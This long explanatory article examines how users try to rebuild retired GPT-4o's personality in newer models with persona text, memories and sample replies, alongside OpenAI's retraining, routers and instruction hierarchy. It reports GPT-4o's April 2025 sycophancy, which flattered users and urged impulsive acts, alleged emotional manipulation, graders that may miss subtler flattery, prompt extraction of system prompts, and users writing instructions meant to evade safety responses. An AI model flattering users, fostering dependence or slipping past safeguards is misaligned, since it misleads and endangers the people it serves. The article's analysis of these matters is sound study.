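# How user communities rebuild the behaviour of retired AI models with shared prompts, memories and instructions

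## GPT-4o's retirement and the users who wanted it back

Reconstruction means trying to make one AI model behave like another that has been retired. Chatbot users do this mostly by writing down how the old model talked, saving that description in a newer model's settings, and adding facts and conversations from before the change. A few train their own model. People share the results in online communities, most visibly after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

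Rebuilding a retired model's behaviour matters for safety because developers sometimes change a model to reduce behaviour they judge harmful. If users can restore that behaviour with a page of instructions, the change protects fewer people than the developer's tests would suggest. But much of what people miss in an old model was never a safety problem, and GPT-4o illustrates the difference well.

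### What users can and cannot change

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's computers, so users can't access the weights and can change only the text that goes in.

The model behind ChatGPT receives more text than the message a user types. OpenAI puts a system prompt before every conversation to set the model's general behaviour. Users can also save custom instructions in their settings, which ChatGPT inserts into each of their conversations. ChatGPT also saves facts and summaries from earlier conversations as memory and supplies them again later. The model receives all of this as one long document with the newest message at the end. The same model can therefore behave rather differently for two people, and its behaviour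 can also change for someone who has edited nothing when OpenAI replaces the model. Users who try to rebuild a retired model's behaviour change the input to make up for the change in the weights.

Software developers use the same models through the API, an interface that lets their programs send text to a model and get a reply, and they write their own system prompts there. OpenAI offers many API models as snapshots, which are fixed versions with a date in the name. For example, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 is GPT-4o as it was on its release day. A snapshot stays the same until OpenAI switches it off, but the model behind an undated name may change.

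A developer can retire a model, meaning withdraw it, from its product and its API at different times. GPT-4o's two retirements were months apart.

### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handled text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original, which Wu did not count. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. Users complained so loudly that Sam Altman, the chief executive, restored it for paying subscribers within days. He said OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep older models.

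The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 considers that the protesters' one clear win in its history of the campaign, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The win was partial, because from late September 2025 ChatGPT could pass a sensitive or emotional message to another model, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in fifteen days. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had promised plenty of notice.

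Access to GPT-4o ended in stages. Business, enterprise and education customers kept access to it in Custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that organisations build on ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of shutdowns.

| Version of GPT-4o | Where people used it | Notice | End of access |
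|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ordinary chats | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

OpenAI shut down the batch on schedule in October, as Batista (2026) reported four days later in *Fim de uma era*. By mid-November, the May 2024 snapshot was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown. The tracking site endoflife.date marks the other models in the batch as ended on the shutdown date. Two dated text snapshots remain available to developers until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for these two, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. It recommends GPT-6 Luna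 as the replacement.

The second row of the table matters more for reconstruction than the last two. In March 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, offered the updated version in the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. Wu found no such snapshot as of August 2026; the newest dated one is from November 2024. So OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the GPT-4o that most subscribers were using when they first protested in the summer of 2025. People who want to rebuild that version cannot put new questions to it, and have to work from old conversations and two surviving snapshots of an earlier state of the model.

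### OpenAI's reasons and the 0.1% figure

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. The first was that users could now find the qualities they had missed elsewhere, because the company had worked on personality and creative help in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for tone. The second was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI added that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use.

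OpenAI did not list safety among those reasons. In the same text, it promised to work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" and on a version of ChatGPT for adults, which suggests, if anything, a move towards fewer restrictions.

Fortune (2026) put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Campaigners disputed the percentage. A petition of 2 February 2026, summarised by 量子位, objected that ChatGPT had for months been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select it at all. The objection is fair, because OpenAI counted people who picked an old model from a menu, apparently as a share of a total that included many people without the menu. The percentage is a reasonable guide to how much traffic the retirement would disrupt, but it doesn't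 reliably show how many people preferred GPT-4o.

The campaign's own numbers also do not show how many people truly felt the loss of GPT-4o. An older petition to keep the model in ChatGPT, open since April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. About thirty people came to a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 28 February. Travelling to a vigil takes far more effort than signing a petition, so the true number could be almost anywhere between the two.

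### Harm and the courts

While some users were campaigning to keep GPT-4o, OpenAI was facing lawsuits over it. According to 量子位, families began suing the company in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven suits together, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

The litigation has since widened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes one week in October 2026 in which eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate complaints and private plaintiffs filed five more. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

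Not all of these lawsuits concern the behaviour that people try to reconstruct. The November 2025 plaintiffs blame GPT-4o by name for its manner, which they say drew people in over weeks. In the case reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive, which would be dangerous advice in any tone. The suits are allegations, and their number does not measure how often GPT-4o did harm.

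OpenAI's statements are stronger evidence, since the company had no incentive to overstate the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had at times "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a passage the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Later that month, Wu notes, it listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. So OpenAI regarded part of GPT-4o's behaviour as a hazard and set out to reduce it in the successor, though it did not give this as its reason for retiring GPT-4o.

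### Who protested, and what they wrote

Two studies have examined the protest, both through posts on X, formerly Twitter, that carried the hashtag #keep4o.

The earlier and smaller study, Lai's (2026) *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, covers the first removal. It collected 1,482 English-language posts, including replies, from 6 to 14 August 2025, written by only 381 accounts. Two researchers marked every post against ten codes and agreed closely. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work, including one from a poster who called the model a partner in their creative business. About 27% described an attachment, in the language of friendship, comfort or bereavement, and 6% described both. Well over half fitted none of the ten codes.

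Lai also examined why private upset became public protest, and the lack of a choice seems to be the reason. Among posts that mentioned losing the ability to choose a model, 27.7% also used the language of rights or consent, against 14.9% of the rest. There was no such link with the language of grief. Of the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half invoked rights. That is a very small sample, and matching words within a post can show only that the two kinds of complaint occur together. Still, the pattern fits what people wrote, such as one user's comment, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

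Wu's study is far larger and runs past the final retirement. It covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked in February 2026. Wu wrote the categories, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted the posts into them. The model labelled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons.

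| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support, continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

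People's demands differed a little from what they missed. In 46% of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42%, they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21%, they wanted OpenAI to stop altering the model's behaviour through routing, system configuration or safety mechanisms.

These percentages deserve some caution. People who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support the campaign, so the corpus cannot show what GPT-4o's users in general thought. Wu kept only original posts and dropped replies and quote posts, where one would expect people to argue or help each other. The average account posted about ten times, and the most committed surely posted more. The machine sorting has been checked for the reasons but not yet for the themes or the demands, using 200 posts that one person and five language models each classified. Agreement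 between the person and the models' majority ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is high enough to believe that relationships and style were both common reasons, but too low to rank 30.6% above 28.2%.

In both studies, protesters rarely wrote about reconstruction. Lai saw few stories of people moving their companion (a chatbot character with whom a user has a personal relationship) to another model, and suggests that many protesters did not think it possible because they saw the character and the model as one thing. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote a user about a companion of that name. In Wu's corpus, only 1,331 posts, 2.3% of those classified, were mainly about alternatives of any kind, including other services and older versions in the API. Perhaps few protesters tried reconstruction, but it is at least as likely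 that they discussed it elsewhere, because people demanding the original back have little reason to promote a substitute under the campaign's hashtag.

Users also grieved over GPT-5.6. OpenAI set its retirement date in November 2026, about four months after its release, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that users called the change painful and the replacement inferior. A news story about reactions is thin evidence, but it suggests that some of the distress comes from losing a familiar model, whatever that model was like.

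### Three separate losses

When people say they want GPT-4o back, they may mean its warmth and style, its readiness to agree with them, or its permissiveness about romance and role-play. OpenAI treated these qualities very differently.

Warmth and style cover GPT-4o's relaxed tone, its emoji, its creative range, and the sense many users had that it picked up on what they left unsaid. Users in Lai's sample called GPT-5 less creative and less nuanced, and one conceded that it might be smarter but added that "a lot of smart people are assholes". OpenAI said it had tried to carry the warmth over into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it did not present any of these traits as a fault to remove. Users who prompt a newer model to be chattier and kinder are therefore not undoing a safety change, and they arguably want the same thing as OpenAI.

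Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the facts support, and OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. Hardly anyone campaigns for sycophancy by name, and Wu's categories of reasons don't include it. But the posts in Lai's sample praise the model for support without judgement, and a reader cannot tell from such a phrase whether the writer valued kindness or the absence of any objection. One critic of the model, whose case VentureBeat reported, argued that users themselves have trouble telling the two apart. In his view, training on people's ratings of its answers had made GPT-4o prone to flattery, emotional mirroring and the reinforcement of delusions, which can look like care in the short term. He saw the campaign's devotion as a symptom of this. That goes too far, since many posts concern work, style or the right to choose, and some users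 mourn GPT-5.6 too. Still, a user's feeling of being understood is not evidence that the model was being honest.

Permissiveness about romance and role-play is the hardest to classify. Fortune reported that users blamed GPT-5.2's extra guardrails, which OpenAI had added partly to discourage the kind of relationship they had built with GPT-4o. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users treated the change as their companion's death, according to research that Lai cites. OpenAI's motives look mixed. It wanted to reduce emotional dependence, which is a safety aim, but it was also planning a freer version of ChatGPT for adults, so at least some of the restriction depended on who was using the product. An adult who gets a newer model to play a romantic partner may be reversing a safety change, or may only be getting round a rule that OpenAI meant to relax for adults.

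In practice, warmth, permissiveness and sycophancy occur together. A companion that calls its user "love", stays in character for months and praises every plan as brave can show all three in a single reply. A user who saves an instruction to "talk like 4o" has not said which of these traits to bring back, and may not know. Any test that scores a reconstruction only by its resemblance to the original has the same ambiguity, because it would count recovered flattery as a success.

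## How developers remove a behaviour, and which changes user text can reach

Whether a user can get an old trait back from a newer model depends on what the developer changed to remove it. This could be the system prompt, the model's weights, the software around the model, or the list of available models. A user's text is fairly effective at overriding a system prompt on tone. It is less effective against training, affects the surrounding software only indirectly, and cannot bring back a model that the developer has switched off.

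### A reply as a conditional probability

At each step of a reply, a language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability that depends on everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen fragments gives the probability of the whole reply:

p(reply | developer text, user instructions, memory, message)

The vertical bar means "given", and everything to its right is input. For every possible input, p assigns a probability to every possible reply. The model's weights determine p, so retraining changes it. Users can change only the input, through their instructions, their messages and, partly, their memory, some of which ChatGPT writes.

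Reconstruction is then a kind of search. The user looks for new instructions and memories that make

p_new(reply | new developer text, new instructions, new memories, message)

come out close to

p_old(reply | old developer text, old instructions, old memories, message)

for the messages the user cares about. Nothing guarantees that such instructions exist. If retraining has made a certain reply unlikely under every input a user could write, no wording will bring it back.

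Most cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the old model called a weak business plan brilliant in 30% of its replies, and the new one does so in 5%. If a saved request for encouragement raises the figure to 20%, it restores 15 of the 25 percentage points that retraining removed. The durability of the change is the share of it that survives, here 40%. If the request raises the figure only to 6%, durability is 96%.

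The developer also decides how user text enters the input. In *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, Willison published the text that a user known as swyx had extracted from ChatGPT on the day custom instructions appeared. OpenAI was inserting the user's profile into the prompt with a note that it was "not relevant to 99% of requests". That wording has probably changed since, but the example shows that developer text can strengthen or weaken the influence of custom instructions without retraining.

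### The four places compared

| Where the developer acts | What changes | How fast | What a user's text can still alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer text in the input | Hours | Tone and other defaults, but not rules that OpenAI ranks above users |
| Further training | The function p | Weeks to months | The input to the new p |
| Router or classifier | Which model answers, or whether a reply gets through | Message by message, once it is running | The conversation that the software reads, but not its rules |
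| Withdrawal | Which functions p are available at all | About a day for an emergency rollback, and two weeks' notice for GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Only the input to other models |

Withdrawal is the crudest of these methods because it removes all of a model's traits, including those nobody had complained about. With training, a developer can at least try to remove flattery while keeping the humour.

### The April 2025 update

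OpenAI's failed update of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how training, the system prompt and withdrawal interact. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's usual training routine. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal replies, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and it adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The mix of signals therefore shapes the model's manner.

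The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial looked good, so it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

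The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Outsiders could see only the change to the prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, set the two versions side by side, using text that a well-known prompt extractor had captured. The earlier prompt told the model to try to "match the user's vibe". The replacement asked for warmth with honesty and told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison added in an update that OpenAI had confirmed the old phrase was not the cause of the sycophancy, although an OpenAI employee had earlier blamed the system message publicly. Other observers reported that the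 phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The fault was in the weights, and the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

OpenAI's emergency fix was a few lines of text, so text can evidently change how much a model flatters. That gives some encouragement to users trying to rebuild GPT-4o, since they can write text too. But OpenAI relied on the prompt alone for less than a day, and it later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts have "a more limited impact" than changes in training. An old system prompt found online is also only part of what produced the old model's behaviour, and a newer model may respond to it differently.

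Users who want "4o" back may well be remembering different versions of it. By May 2025, less than a year after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI had already issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness.

### Retraining for GPT-5, and what OpenAI measured

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, which changed the model's weights. It collected conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. A separate update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 addressed mental distress and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 clinicians advised on that work, which OpenAI described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

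| Behaviour | Models compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-4o and GPT-5's main chat model | Fixed set of test messages | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| Sycophancy | The same two | Random sample of live replies in early trials | 69% less common for free users, 75% for paying users |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5 of August and of October 2025 | Estimate from live traffic | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
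| Emotional reliance | The same two | Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-4o and GPT-5 of October 2025 | Clinicians' ratings (n=507) | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The two sycophancy results agree reasonably well, since the test score fell by about 64%. The live figures are preliminary but more useful, because they come from what ordinary users typed. The scores need some caution because OpenAI trained the model against one measure of sycophancy and then reported another, presumably similar, measure. A model can learn to avoid the flattery a grader recognises and keep subtler forms.

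The 80% figure for emotional reliance measures improvement over the GPT-5 of August 2025, so it does not show how far OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o. On the automated test, unacceptable replies fell from about half to under 3%, a drop of roughly 95%. OpenAI had already claimed that the original GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance. If so, the drop from GPT-4o should have been even larger, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a drop of only 42%. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the tests used different conversations and clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The 42% is still the best available estimate of what changed for someone who moved from GPT-4o to its successor, and it means that more than half of the undesired replies remained on hard cases.

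These cases were deliberately hard. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. It also reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on the emotional reliance test, while the October version scored 0.976. So when users first protested in August that GPT-5 was cold, the model was still failing about half of OpenAI's hardest cases of emotional reliance. OpenAI's main training against emotional dependence came later, so it cannot have removed whatever those users missed.

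Later models did not improve steadily. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released in November 2025 as a more conversational model, did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, but better than the August one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a similar decline in live use, but with little statistical confidence. The more conversational manner may have made the model slightly less safe, but one small regression can't establish that. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI then said that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions.

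By April 2026 OpenAI was testing its models with simulated users who keep talking and adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that checks every reply in such a conversation, whereas earlier tests checked only the last. This is closer to how people use AI companions, where problems may take weeks to develop. The newest system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra equals or beats GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety evaluation with challenging prompts. But OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and test conversations change, so these results can't be combined into a single measure of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.

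Outsiders cannot easily check the figures either. Willison complained that OpenAI publishes "vanishingly little detail" about what its main set of safety tests contains. OpenAI does say that the fixed test conversations are typically very long and that their earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models. A user who pastes old GPT-4o chats into a new model creates a fairly similar input. A high score therefore suggests that the new model can avoid continuing in the old one's manner, at least when the old replies were plainly bad. The score doesn't measure how the model responds when a user adds persona text, a written description of a character, and asks the model to play that character.

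### Routers and other software outside the model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as several models behind a router. The router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. It bases the choice on the type of conversation, its complexity and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". At first, the router's purpose was mostly to match the model's effort to the difficulty of the request.

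On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It said it would do this because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to get round them. Wu records that on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch might happen in the middle of a chat.

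With a router, the formula needs another term. If r(k | input) is the probability that the router picks model k, and p_k is that model's function, then

p(reply | input) = Σ r(k | input) × p_k(reply | input)

where the sum runs over all the models available. A user's words appear in both terms, because the router reads the conversation too. But the user writes neither r nor the rule that decides what counts as sensitive. Even if the chosen model receives exactly the same persona text, it may respond to it quite differently. A companion can keep its voice through a hundred messages about dinner and lose it in the one where the user mentions despair.

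That may be the worst time for a character to change for someone attached to it, but OpenAI sees it as the time when the older model was most likely to do harm. A router also lets a developer keep a popular model available and withhold it only from conversations that cause concern, which is much narrower than retiring the model.

Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, are another outside safeguard. They can help stop harmful material even when the main model would produce it. ChatGPT can also use what OpenAI calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. In the formula, safety context is developer text, but OpenAI's system derives it from the user's own history and the user can't edit it. OpenAI has limited related safety summaries to cases of self-harm and harm to others, and found that everyday chats with and without them were broadly comparable,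 so they should make little difference to someone who only wants an old model's humour back.

OpenAI usually tests the model without these layers, so it expects fewer violations in the real product than its estimates for GPT-5.5 alone suggest. For the same reason, persona text that works through the API may work less well in ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI allows users to override

The formula shows what users can influence, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out what OpenAI intends them to change. The Model Spec is a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The 27 October version gives every instruction a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

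| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers using the API, plus some defaults | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | The person chatting, plus some defaults | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults explicitly |
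| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |

Root rules mostly forbid the model from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the ranking of instructions. System rules can vary with the product or the user's age. Custom instructions are not supposed to override either kind of rule. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for the API can write their own developer message, which ranks one level above custom instructions but still below root and system rules.

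The difference between the two lowest levels, user-level defaults and guidelines, matters most for reconstruction. A user can change a guideline without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. User-level defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), so only an explicit instruction can change them.

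On that reading, a model told to "talk like 4o" should take on GPT-4o's warmth but keep its own standards of honesty, because the user has asked for a manner, not false praise. But OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy as a default rather than a hard rule, so an adult who plainly asks for more praise is asking for something the Model Spec lets users change, even though OpenAI spent a good deal of training on reducing sycophancy. If such a request easily undoes the effect of that training, the model has not necessarily broken its rules.

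OpenAI treats emotional dependence more strictly. Its tests count replies that foster dependence as disallowed content, and it says GPT-6 Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse romantic role-play with anyone known or predicted to be under 18. The extra principles for teenagers date from December 2025, when the company published *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI states no general ban on romantic role-play for adults, so an adult may ask for a romantic character, but that character should not tell the user that it is all they need.

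In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT, "customization, personalization, and localization" should never override anything above the guideline level. This more plausibly restricts how OpenAI tailors ChatGPT than what users may explicitly request, because it appears in a list of OpenAI's commitments about its own products. Taken literally, though, it would stop saved custom instructions from changing even the user-level defaults.

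Unlike a user's request, quoted text, uploaded files and the model's own earlier replies carry no authority by default, so the model should not follow an order inside a pasted chat log unless the user asks it to. But the log is still part of the input, and p depends on all of the input. Two hundred affectionate replies in the log can make another affectionate reply more likely, even if none of them contains an instruction.

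The ranking depends on OpenAI training its models to follow it, and they sometimes fail to. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April 2025 update as a case in which OpenAI shipped behaviour that the Model Spec prohibited.

Models have since become much better at handling direct conflicts between levels. The main GPT-5 chat model did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of such conflicts. In one, a system message forbade the phrase "access granted" and a user tried to extract it. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was 99.99% robust on its newer tests, in which users try to override system or developer instructions. A request for a devoted, endlessly encouraging friend may not contradict any single instruction, so these results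 are weak evidence of how the model will respond to it.

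## Rewriting the old character as instructions and writing samples

Users most often attempt a reconstruction by writing persona text and saving it where a newer model will receive it with every message. The public guides differ in detail but describe roughly the same procedure. The user collects a description of the old model's manner, rewrites it as directives, shortens them to fit a settings field, adds samples of old replies, tests the result in new conversations and revises it.

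### Asking the old model to describe itself

Guide writers advise starting while the old model is still available. In early 2026, flamekeptfox published a framework in *When Platforms Shift or Access Gets Lost* with ten sections of questions for the companion. The companion drafts the answers and the user corrects them over several rounds. The questions on voice cover sentence length, swearing, the moods the companion moves between and what brings each one on. Another section lists ways of speaking that would be wrong for the character.

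*Seed Protocol*, by lusiayingying, includes a countdown to GPT-4o's retirement and a seven-step web form that collects a companion's catchphrases, verbal habits and sentence length. The form's 30-minute version skips the step on language but includes a letter from the companion to its future self, which still preserves a sample of its prose.

In *AI companion porting*, Weathergirl uses an interview form that covers archetypes, fears, childhood, favourite films, a car and pets in under 400 words. The form has no questions about phrasing or rhythm. Weathergirl expects the writing style to survive anyway, on the theory that a chatbot's personality attaches to archetypes. Weathergirl says this theory came from trial and error.

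*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, reports a simpler tip. The user asks the companion once to describe its own style in detail, saves the description, and puts it back into custom instructions whenever the character drifts. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gives similar advice for its own model retirements in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which suggests asking Claude to review the conversations a user valued most and write instructions for itself from them.

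Anthropic's version is probably better because it starts from actual replies. A model can't reliably inspect its own weights, so when someone asks about its manner, it writes a plausible answer based on the text in its context. A companion that has often called itself wry will probably describe itself as wry, whether or not its replies are.

Even descriptions based on real text vary from one attempt to the next. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a model read ten blog posts by one person and list five distinctive traits of style, and repeated this three times for each of ten bloggers. The lists for the same blogger overlapped by 0.22 on average, where 1 means identical, so two lists typically had just under two traits in common.

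### Turning traits into directives

Users have to turn a description of the old character into instructions a model can follow. In *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8*, Rob covers moving a companion called Lani from ChatGPT to Claude. ChatGPT had saved a memory that Rob preferred full sentences to fragments. He rewrote it for Lani's persona file as "Always use full, flowing sentences instead of short fragments." He put facts about their shared past in separate memory files.

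Other people write traits as levels. *Bringing Back GPT-4o's Warmth*, a copy-and-paste instruction set for GPT-5, sets warmth, agreeableness and compliments to "high" and humour to "medium–high". It doesn't define these levels, so their effect may vary between models. It also limits compliments to factually accurate ones, a sensible attempt to restore the warmth without the flattery, but asking for high agreeableness works against this.

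The "4o compatibility prompt" in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-4o is going away on February 13* tells the newer model to act like GPT-4o, but also to be direct and neutral and to avoid cheerleading. TechRadar presents this as a cure for sycophancy in the GPT-5 models, although OpenAI's own tests found GPT-4o more sycophantic. The prompt would suit someone who mainly used GPT-4o to edit text but disappoint someone who missed it as a friend.

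Some users, as Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, found, also write instructions meant to avoid safety responses.

### Fitting the text into the settings field

| Where the text goes | Limit in characters |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom instructions, Free and Go plans | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT custom instructions, Plus and higher plans | 5,000 |
| Instructions for a ChatGPT project | 8,000 |
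| Grok, general instructions | 5,000 |
| Grok, project instructions | 12,000 |

The first two limits come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. The others are Rob's figures and may have changed since. *Custom Instructions Should Be Managed Like Mission-Critical Prompts*, by sfeilden, reports that OpenAI confirmed the 5,000-character limit on 15 July 2026. Rob's guide gives the earlier limits as 1,500 characters for instructions and 1,500 for facts about the user.

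At about six characters per English word, including the space, 1,500 characters is roughly 250 words and 5,000 is a little over 800. Guide writers therefore work hard to compress their text. Weathergirl recommends under 400 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), or about 2,000 characters, which is still too long for a free ChatGPT account. Weathergirl also keeps a 65-page version for models that can handle the length. Flamekeptfox also recommends having both a full archive and a compact "Continuity Key" for the settings field.

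Users don't have to fill the larger field. Sfeilden, who uses ChatGPT for office work, warns that long instructions become repetitive, contradictory and outdated, and recommends the smallest set that reliably helps. The warning also applies to persona text, because a page of adjectives collected over a year can easily contain contradictions, such as describing a character as always calm and always teasing.

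Longer text can go in a project, a ChatGPT feature that gives a group of conversations its own instructions and files. Some guides also recommend a custom GPT. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, personal accounts can no longer create new ones, though owners who meet the plan's requirements can still edit existing ones.

### Adding samples of old replies

If the directives don't get the tone right, Rob suggests copying five to ten of the companion's old replies, each 200 to 400 words long, into a text file. The user adds a line at the top asking the model to imitate this style, uploads the file to the project and opens a new conversation. The file will be 1,000 to 4,000 words long, or roughly 6,000 to 24,000 characters, so it won't fit even in the larger custom instructions field.

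Rob prefers to first show the samples to the new model and ask which instructions would bring its writing closer to them. OpenAI Academy teaches a similar exercise for a user's own writing. The user pastes in examples, asks for a summary of word choice, sentence length and formality, and then asks the model to match the style in a new draft.

Writing samples can carry information that an instruction leaves out. If the model's input contains eight replies that answer the question immediately, run to three paragraphs and end on a dry aside, the model becomes more likely to write another reply like them, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. An instruction can include only what the user noticed and managed to describe, and it rarely specifies how often a habit occurred or what it occurred alongside.

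The measured advantage of samples is much smaller than this argument suggests. Sawant had a model write 1,000 texts in the style of 50 bloggers, giving it different information about each blogger. Sawant evaluated the results with LUAR, software that estimates from style how likely two texts are to share an author, and with a second language model, which judged whether the same person could have written both texts.

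| What the model received, or what Sawant compared | Similarity to the blogger (LUAR) | Judged to be by the same author |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the topic only | 0.484 | 22% |
| Five of the blogger's posts | 0.508 | 31% |
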